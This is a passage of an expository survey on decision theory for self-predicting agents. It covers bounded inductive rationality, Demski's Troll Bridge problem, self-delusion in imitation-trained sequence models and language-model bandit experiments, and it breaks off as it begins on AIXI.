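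If an agent does whatever a predictor announces it will do, the predictor can choose the agent's action by choosing what to announce. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent still chooses how it responds to each announcement. If it takes the $10 regardless of what it hears, the only accurate announcement is that it will take the $10.

### Testing promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, states an estimate of that option's reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. They define no rewards for the options the agent doesn't pick, and so avoid asking what reward an untaken action would have brought.

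The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over the tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

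- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record over those rounds must fall towards minus infinity.

The second condition means that an agent may keep ignoring an attractive promise only if tests have shown that the promise is unreliable. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 gives a reward of 1. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1", it gets 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, it must earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 in nearly every round.

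Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one around an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets from following its recommendation. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 promises a reward of 0.5 for taking the $5, and hypothesis 2 promises 1 for taking the $10. Both start with no wealth and receive their allowances before bidding.

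| Round | Bid for the $5 | Bid for the $10 | Note taken | Wealth of hypothesis 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | $5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | $5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | $10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $10 | 1.05 |

In Garrabrant's market, a trader who was right about the $10 could never profit from it, because the agent never took the $10. Here, if a hypothesis that favors the $10 wins the auction, the agent takes the $10, which tests the hypothesis's claim.

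The agent also tests false promises, but less and less often. A hypothesis that loses 0.5 every time it wins, and receives an allowance of 1/(9n) in round n, can win only three times in the first million rounds. This means far fewer tests than exploring at a fixed rate, but the tests never stop altogether, and even one is unacceptable if the option is fatal.

The theory also handles a problem that logically omniscient agents cannot. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picked the better option would know which one it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that the first option reliably gives 0.5 and that the second gives nothing whenever it tries it, so it learns to take the first in nearly every round. Each time it does,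 an onlooker could say that the second option would have given more, but no hypothesis can earn that reward by recommending the second option.

More generally, suppose that in every round some option gives a reward of at least L if the agent takes it, and that a fast program can identify this option and compute L, which may vary between rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of L. A similar result covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. For example, if one option's reward is a binary digit far into the expansion of π and the other's is a known amount, the agent learns to take the known amount when it is above 0.5, provided that it cannot predict the digits.

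The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable in every round, because a hypothesis that promises the million for taking one box is then correct. Garrabrant's variant shows how much this condition matters. There the prediction is a market price that does not respond to what the agent does in the current round. If a fast program can compute the price, a hypothesis can recommend the $10 and promise exactly $10 plus the bonus. That promise always comes true, so the agent learns to take the $10, just as the exploring agent does.

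Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents' play can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern in which both get more than they could guarantee themselves alone. This is possible because the two conditions do not specify in which rounds an agent must test a hypothesis. If the agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, defection earns little in those tests and neither agent has reason to adopt it. This resembles Spohn's dependency equilibria, where rare defections coincide. But the theorem does not guarantee cooperation, since it also allows play very close to constant mutual defection.

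These guarantees concern averages over an endless series of decisions. An agent that meets both conditions may still choose badly for any finite number of rounds, and the theory does not cover a decision that the agent will face only once. The agent also cannot cover every hypothesis as powerful as itself. Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers all hypotheses computable within a given time limit must itself run longer than that limit, though slightly longer is enough.

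## The Troll Bridge problem, 2019

The chicken rule and exploration sometimes make an agent take actions it does not think are best, so that it can reason properly about them. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), these safeguards lead the agent to a bad decision. The agent comes to a bridge with a troll underneath, who blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it doesn't, and not crossing is worth 0.

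Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who had used a similar example against the "trolljecture", Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length can identify the real consequences of an action. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### The proof that crossing is bad

In the first version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the bad reason for crossing is an inconsistency in PA. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that crossing is a good idea, so an agent relying on one could cross without any real grounds.

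```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    for u = 10, then 0, then -10:
        if PA proves A() = cross → U() = u: return cross
        if PA proves A() = stay → U() = u: return stay
```

The agent looks for proofs of the best payoff first, which builds the chicken rule into its search. The search never reaches −10, because PA can always prove that staying yields 0.

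Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Together with B, either statement implies that the agent does not cross. So PA proves that it does not cross.
4. PA then also proves that crossing yields 10, so the agent crosses at the first step of its search. PA can check this, so it proves that the agent crosses.
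5. PA has now proved a contradiction. It is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove any better payoff for crossing, so the agent stays and gets 0, while a program that simply crossed would get 10.

A reader of the post suspected that the result depended on Demski's original agent staying by default when its search failed. Demski replied that the proof also works for agents that never need a default, like the program above.

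The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem because the agent can also prove what the $10 note pays. On the bridge, PA cannot prove that crossing yields 10, so no such proof competes with B. If PA is consistent, it never proves that the agent stays, so the chicken rule never triggers. The rule also helps make B provable, because once B is provable, the agent would cross only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. Demski calls this a catch-22, since an agent is open to spurious proofs without the chicken rule but cannot cross the bridge with it.

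### Agents with probabilities and exploration

Demski does not blame the first agent for not crossing, because it acts only on proofs and could never have proved that the bridge was safe, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up troubles him. An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is faulty, crossing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

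But such an agent also refuses to cross, given three assumptions that it can use when reasoning about itself:

- Its beliefs respect logic, so it gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes.
- It follows a chicken rule, crossing if its probability of crossing is zero and staying if its probability of staying is zero. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if they are equal.
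- The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent's logic proves B and the agent crosses. If it had given crossing a positive probability, its conditional expected utility would have been −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it would have stayed. It must therefore have given crossing a probability of zero and crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, B is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent proves B and stays.

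The size of the penalty makes no difference. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, the agent would still give up the chance to gain 10, because it is certain there will be an explosion if it crosses. The malfunction example had the same structure, except that here the agent proves the odd belief that was assumed there.

Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The tickle defence helps little, because the agent would first have to establish that its logic was consistent.

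A natural remedy is to make the agent cross occasionally and see what happens. To model this, Demski assumes that the agent faces the bridge many times and sometimes tosses a coin to decide, and that the troll counts this exploration as a bad reason to cross. If the agent has proved B for some round and still crosses, it must be exploring or using the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in either case. The proof therefore works as before. The agent now crosses only when it explores, and each explosion confirms what it has proved.

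Demski claims that the argument also applies to a logical inductor, which is not logically omniscient. The inductor might cross safely for a long time and seem to learn that the bridge is safe, then find the proof and stop crossing. He leaves out his proof that the argument extends to this case. One reader noted that Löb's theorem does not directly apply to what an agent can prove in a limited search. Demski agreed that the argument then needs some further assumptions and a version of the theorem for limited provers.

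### Whether the agent is right to refuse

Another reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross.

This is a good defence of the agent that acts only on proofs, but not of the agent that uses probabilities, which can cross without proving that crossing is safe. Demski compares this second agent to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. She judges the move by what it would indicate about her before working out whether it is good.

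The reader replied that a weak player unsure of the checkmate may sensibly rely on the rule that queen sacrifices usually fail. Demski accepts this. A player may use what she already knows about her skill, but she should not lower her estimate of it just because she is imagining the move. The agent on the bridge does something similar, because its only evidence that its logic is faulty is that it imagines itself crossing.

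A third commenter argued that an onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it step on to the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same inference to decide whether to step on. Demski agreed. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory disagree, and told him it makes perfect sense for the agent to think that its action controls whether PA is consistent.

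One could also object that the problem is unfair. Alex Appel's *Musings on Exploration* (2018) argues that a troll can target almost any method of exploration. If an agent explores by overestimating untried actions or by valuing new information, the troll can watch for that instead of coin tosses. It could even punish people for thinking that they feel like doing something unusual. Appel points out that randomized trials are one of the best ways to learn what causes what, so nobody should expect an agent to do well in an environment that punishes such trials.

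This seems right about trolls that punish only exploration. But it doesn't answer the version in which the troll responds only to an inconsistency in PA, since a consistent agent could cross that bridge without penalty. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) sets two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross and be fine. With a simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning, the problem fails the first test, because the agent will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. If the troll also punishes every crossing that lacks a record of earlier successes, the problem fails the second test, because no agent can build such a record.

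### Conditional beliefs and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent did something that it may not do. Both agents treat their conditional beliefs as counterfactuals. They add "I cross" to what they know and see what follows, as they would with any new observation. From this assumption they conclude that PA is inconsistent, although nobody thinks that crossing a bridge could make it inconsistent.

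*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the error in the step from the agent's action back to the proof search that produced it. That step is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. In a causal graph, intervening on the action would cut the link between them, but nobody has a satisfactory way to do the same with logical statements.

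Eisenstat himself responded by doing without a general method. On this view, an agent may hold many different beliefs about what would happen if it crossed, just as probability theory allows many different starting beliefs. The main constraint is that the agent's belief about an action must match the result whenever it takes that action. Proving B then doesn't force the agent to stay, because it can still believe that crossing would yield 10. Step 6 of the proof no longer follows, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

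Demski objects that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it would accept that together guarantee a loss. Eisenstat came to accept this argument. One commenter found it less decisive and worried about how the person offering the bets fits into the agent's world.

Demski also doubts that such an agent would learn properly. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the large box.

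| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis that the contents are fixed | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Hypothesis that the contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

If the agent takes one box and receives $10, p becomes 1. An agent that mostly believes the first hypothesis concludes that taking both boxes would have paid $11, and nothing tests this figure. In a market that prices counterfactuals directly, traders who bet that taking both boxes would have paid only $1 probably lose their money. With ordinary conditional bets, they would get their money back because the agent did not take both boxes.

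Demski therefore wants counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in fact, but lets them differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent with probabilities has counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and chooses by these. If it supposes that B is provable, its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10. It would therefore still cross because crossing looks best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The agent cannot show that B is true if provable, so it cannot use the argument to prove B. Its conditional expectation for crossing can then also be 10, which avoids the disagreement that would allow a Dutch book.

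The troll could treat any gap between the two expectations as a bad reason for crossing. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason as EDT agents do. EDT agents don't cross either, so there would be no dilemma left.

This shows that the two expectations can agree on the bridge, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to have suitable counterfactuals in general. A reader objected that having the agent believe, whatever happens, that crossing would yield 10 doesn't solve the problem. The reader also suspected that any precise theory of counterfactuals would allow a new troll, which checks the consistency of that theory rather than that of PA.

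Demski's suggestions include using conditional bets whose prices need not follow proofs. A bet that the bridge will explode if the agent crosses would be refunded whenever the agent stayed, and would lose whenever the agent crossed safely. A record of safe crossings could then outweigh the proof. This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even when the condition has positive probability, which Demski recognizes as radical. He had not constructed a complete theory of this kind when he wrote.

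### Judging policies and learning from safe crossings

Choosing a policy in advance helps with several related problems. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which then determines how the agent uses the inductor's later beliefs. The agent learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but it still seems to fail at Troll Bridge. To learn good policies, the agent needs an early stage that grows longer over time, and eventually that stage is long enough for it to find the proof that crossing is bad. Slower growth only delays this. Demski gives a proof sketch for this failure but says he had not checked it in detail.

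A reader proposed that the agent stop thinking when further thought looks harmful, or return to its earlier beliefs after finding the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent may find it before its beliefs are good enough for it to judge when to stop. An agent that did stop might also be wrong about which thoughts were harmful, and would then have no way to correct the mistake.

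Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) has the best-supported positive result. In its version of the problem, crossing safely is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0, and the troll punishes exploration. Appel starts with a wealthy trader, called the enforcer, who buys shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying.

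The enforcer may fail in a standard logical inductor. Once a statement is proved, traders can bet on it without risk, so one of them can bet an enormous sum and overwhelm the enforcer. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore stop the agent from crossing, which is the implication that Löb's theorem requires. Appel blocks this implication by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once. The enforcer's opponents then have to wear it down gradually by selling shares at about 51 cents. If 2% of crossings are exploratory, each share is worth 98 cents on average, so the opponents lose about 47 cents a share and are very unlikely to succeed.

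Appel calls the solution "horribly hacky" and acknowledges that it has gaps. The argument assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market as readily as news of explosions, and it relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler who faces bad odds and a much richer opponent will almost never catch up. The modified market is also not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow fast enough can exploit it. Appel says, however, that all the theorems in the original paper on logical induction still hold.

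Demski later objected that the agent crosses only because its beliefs follow logic loosely. Making them follow logic more closely would remove an opportunity to exploit the market, but could stop the agent from crossing. He would like a reason for the looseness besides the fact that it helps here. Appel's limit on trading applies to every proof, including those that experience supports, so the safe crossings do not fully justify it, even if they are a reason to distrust this particular proof.

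### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that cannot assume that any of their hypotheses describes the world correctly. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, says in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it draws on imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists had used before. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers actions that do well even under the least favorable distribution in the set.

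It is unclear how to formulate Troll Bridge for an infra-Bayesian agent. The argument needs an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves, and Demski observes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that infra-Bayesian agents don't have this property. He thinks they might well learn to cross by discarding hypotheses that lead them to stay, but that this would not explain how an agent that reasons logically should think about the bridge. A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but did not know what would result.

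A later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses self-prediction more directly. It requires an agent to be uncertain about its own future behavior without assigning that behavior a single probability, because otherwise its counterfactuals fail. This resembles Levi and Spohn's ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own acts, but it also covers later choices. The requirement alone does not show that an infra-Bayesian agent would cross the bridge.

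## Sequence models that learn from their own actions: 2010 to the present

The agent on Demski's bridge comes to doubt its logic merely by imagining itself crossing. A program that learns by imitation can make a similar mistake about the world after it acts. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word of a text. A model trained on records of what skilled people did can also act, by doing what it predicts they would do next. But those people may have known something that isn't in the records, and then each recorded action is evidence of what they knew. If the model treats its own action as one of theirs, it becomes confident about the missing fact without having learned anything about it.

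Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu has tacos. When asked again, it goes back to saying cheeseburgers. On their account, the assistant treats its own earlier sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

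### The prize-or-frog game

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew beforehand.

When the model only watches the expert, it starts by giving each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts that the prize will appear.

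Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. The same inference then gives probability 1 that the prize is in whichever box it picked, but half the time that box contains a frog.

The location of the prize influenced the expert's choice but does not influence the model's. Ortega and colleagues therefore have the model treat its action as an intervention, which cuts the causal arrow from the location to the choice. After choosing, the model still gives each location a probability of one half. This works only if the model represents the arrow's direction correctly. If someone filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen box, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and the correct probability for box 1 would be one.

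### The factor that intervention removes

The mistake does not require a perfect expert. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and a demonstrator who knows the state picks action 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. A model that takes action 1 and conditions on it calculates

P(state 1 | action 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If it intervenes instead, the probability stays at 0.5.

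Conditioning also makes the model more likely to repeat its actions. When its confidence in state 1 is 0.9, it predicts that a demonstrator would take action 1 next with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it takes action 1 with that probability. A second action 1 raises its confidence in state 1 to about 0.988. If its observations carry no information about the state, it eventually becomes almost certain of one of the two states, each with probability one half, regardless of which is true.

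Usually the model does observe something. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the action in that state, and then by the probability of the observation given both. Dividing by the sum over all states θ′ gives

p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(a | θ′) p(o | θ′, a).

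An intervention replaces p(a | θ) with a probability that is the same in every state, because the model chose without access to the state. A factor that is the same in every state cancels, which leaves

p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) p(o | θ′, a).

The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), the evidence from the action itself. The action remains in p(o | θ, a) because the meaning of an observation depends on the action that produced it.

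Ortega and colleagues apply this to a slot machine with five arms (a "multi-armed bandit"). The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A demonstrator who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned from this demonstrator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing.

| | Prior | Probability of pulling arm 3 | Probability of no reward |
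|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Another given arm is best | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The failure should count against arm 3, and it does if the model treats its pull as an intervention, since its probability that arm 3 is best then falls from 20% to about 8%. If the model conditions on the pull, the probability rises to 33%, because the pull is stronger evidence than the missing reward. In one 20-round simulation, a conditioning model pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and collected five rewards, although arm 1 was best. The other two conditioning models settled on arm 2 and arm 1. All three intervening models tried several arms and ended mostly on arm 1. Three runs of each kind are too few to prove much, but the probability update explains why the first model kept pulling arm 3.

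The two posteriors agree if the model can observe the hidden state, because only one state then remains in the sum and p(a | θ) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The tickle defence uses the same reasoning, with the urge to smoke in place of θ. The posteriors nearly agree if the observations almost reveal the state, so Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical settings.

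### Ortega and Braun's control rule

The idea goes back to work that Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then both at the University of Cambridge, published in 2010. They considered a designer who has an expert program for every possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. An obvious solution is a Bayesian mixture, which gives each expert more weight the better it has predicted everything so far. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) shows that if the agent only observes, this mixture stays as close as possible, on average, to the right expert's predictions. An agent that acts, however, would also count its own outputs as data.

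To explain what is wrong with that, Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, describe a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to her evidence. But suppose she sends it to the source of the original data, and the source's next output depends on it. She then needs the simulated data to interpret that output. She should take it as given when she calculates how probable the output was, but not count it as evidence in its own right.

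The agent they derive from this follows what they call the Bayesian control rule. In each round, it:

1. draws one of the possible environments at random, according to its current probabilities;
2. takes an action that the expert for that environment would take;
3. observes the result and updates its probabilities using p(o | θ, a) alone.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. The agent may assign a probability to its next action, which Levi and Spohn would forbid. But it satisfies Gaifman's weaker constraint, because its choices never change its probabilities for the environments.

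Ortega and Braun tested the rule in a simulation with two environments. The experts' action probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, as in the case above, but the observations were much less informative, at 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that conditioned on its actions sometimes settled on the wrong expert, while an agent that followed the control rule always settled on the right one. For the conditioning agent, one action favors an environment by 9 to 1 and one observation by only 3 to 2, so it takes six contrary observations to outweigh a single action.

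The control rule does not always find the right expert. Two hypotheses may make the same predictions about everything the agent sees under one policy and differ only in a region the agent would reach by following another policy for a long time. An agent that keeps switching policies too soon never reaches that region. Ortega and Braun therefore prove convergence only under further conditions. Treating actions as interventions removes false evidence, but the agent still has to explore to get the evidence it lacks, as in the five-and-ten problem.

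### Counterfactual teaching

To intervene, an agent needs a causal model that includes the hidden fact. A language model has no such graph to cut, since it only computes probabilities for the next word from the words so far. Ortega and colleagues propose to train the model so that these probabilities already treat its past actions as interventions. Their procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching, works as follows:

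1. The trainer draws a hidden state and shows it to an expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's action, then draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same position. The trainer penalizes the model for giving that action a low probability, then discards the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the model's action, and the trainer scores the model's prediction of the response in the ordinary way.

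Since the model never sees the state, its past actions carry no information about it beyond what earlier responses have already revealed. The model therefore learns in training not to treat those actions as evidence. In the two-state case, after the model has taken action 1, the state is still equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the model learns to predict that the expert would choose action 1 next with probability 0.5. If it had been trained on recordings of the demonstrator, it would have learned a probability of 0.82.

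This requires an expert who knows the hidden state and is available throughout training, including in situations that only the model's mistakes would produce. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because if the model takes action 2 where the recorded expert took action 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with action 2 doesn't help, because its hidden state may be different. Adding more recordings would not fix this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

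Later proposals replace the expert with access to the environment. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the imitator first explores with its own policy and learns to infer the hidden fact from what it observes. It then uses that skill to infer what the recorded experts knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues for training on recordings first, because the model can learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from them, and a little further training on the right distribution removes the delusion.

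### When the action shares a cause with the hidden fact

Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This is true if the hidden fact θ does not influence the action and nothing influences both. They justify these assumptions by pointing out that the model chooses without knowing θ. But an agent's choice can be statistically dependent on a fact the agent doesn't know.

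Suppose the hidden fact is which box an exact copy of the model has opened, given the same input and the same random numbers. The model can't determine the answer until it chooses, but its own choice then reveals which box the copy opened. If the model treats that choice as an intervention, its probability stays at 0.5 and it discards conclusive evidence. Similarly, a doctor who orders a test before she can say why may reasonably become more worried about the patient, because symptoms she has only half noticed may have prompted the order.

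In these cases p(a | θ) belongs in the calculation, provided that it describes the agent itself. The model in the prize-or-frog game used the expert's probabilities for its own action. Its own probability of choosing box 1 was one half wherever the prize was. If it had conditioned using that figure, its probability that the prize was in box 1 would have stayed at one half, exactly as if it had intervened. So the delusion comes from a false self-model, and conditioning on one's own action is harmless when the self-model is accurate. The embedded Bayesian agents of 2025 do condition on their actions, so the accuracy of their self-models matters much more.

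### What experiments on language models have found

In 2021, language models learned mainly by predicting text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own actions. This should weaken self-delusion, because those actions don't depend on a demonstrator's hidden knowledge. The experiments below all used models available by March 2026, so they don't show how far the newest agents share the problem.

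In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models invented histories of play on a ten-armed bandit. The arms in each history were chosen at random, and the last one was then repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, though it tended to settle on the best of the few arms it had tried. After reinforcement learning, the small model's rate fell from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but it stayed high when the run of repetitions was long. Schmied and colleagues suspect the bias comes from training on text, which fits the theory.

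Getting stuck on one arm is weaker evidence. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that, within an episode, language models trained on bandits picked the best arm either almost always or very rarely. Ortega and Braun's conditioning agent would produce the same pattern, but so would an agent that treats its actions correctly and stops exploring after a lucky reward. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) is ambiguous in the same way. Offered two equally good arms, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model nearly always started with the one labelled X, and early rewards kept them there. With one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for people, so most of its runs must have stayed almost entirely with one arm. This didn't reduce the models' expected rewards, because the arms were equally good,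 and the models did find the better arm when there was one.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of a model's past errors from that of a long history. In each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. They replaced its earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether it updated the total correctly in turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model failed. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

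Here the hidden fact is how competent the writer of the history was. If an experimenter inserted the errors, they are not evidence about the model's own competence, so a model that continues in the same style makes the prize-or-frog mistake. The model's own errors are a harder case because they may share a cause with its next error. A prediction of further errors could then be accurate, and the model would help make it true by acting on it.

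Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce successful answers instead of likely continuations, or that they worked through each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Removing earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, which gives some support to the second explanation.

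But reasoning does not always solve the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback, and even when they successfully checked the attempts themselves. Self-delusion does not easily explain this, because in the formula for p(θ | a, o), a clear report that an attempt failed should outweigh whatever the attempt suggested. Some of the effect is probably copying.

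The simplest remedy is to hide the model's earlier outputs. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data, and later for code that used another. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was hidden. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text, as judged by another language model. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality slightly in the main test, where most of them came from other models, but often made little difference when they were the tested model's own.

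The two posteriors help explain why hiding all of the model's earlier replies is too crude. An intervention drops p(a | θ) but keeps the action in p(o | θ, a), whereas deleting a reply removes the action from both terms. If a user complains that the second reference in a list doesn't work, the model needs the list to understand the complaint. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to decide, for each new message, whether the model should see its earlier replies. Using a classifier is much less precise than an intervention, but it requires neither a causal model nor an expert who knows the hidden fact.

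## Universal agents that predict themselves: from AIXI to Joint AIXI, 2015 to 2025

Ortega and Braun's control rule keeps an agent from treating its own actions as evidence about the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, doesn't treat its actions as evidence either, because its hypotheses predict only what it perceives. Several later agents also aim to learn any computable world, but they predict their own behavior as well.

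### AIXI and why it cannot contain itself

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses actions to maximize its expected total reward, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) treats it as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Its hypotheses are environments. An environment ν gives a probability for each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and averages their predictions:

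ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ actions), summed over all environments ν.

The weight w(ν) is larger for environments that a short program can describe. The double bar means that an environment responds to actions without predicting them. AIXI updates these weights after each percept, but it never treats its own actions as evidence for or against an environment.

AIXI therefore has no self-model. It is like the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, and it has no hypothesis in which something in the world rewrites its program.

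Adding predictions of its actions would not be enough, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. To choose an action, it has to weigh infinitely many programs, including some that never finish running, and no program can do this exactly. AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI. A larger set of hypotheses could include such a world, but an agent that weighed the larger set would normally be harder to compute than any hypothesis in it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe this as typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

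### Conditioning on an action or on a whole policy

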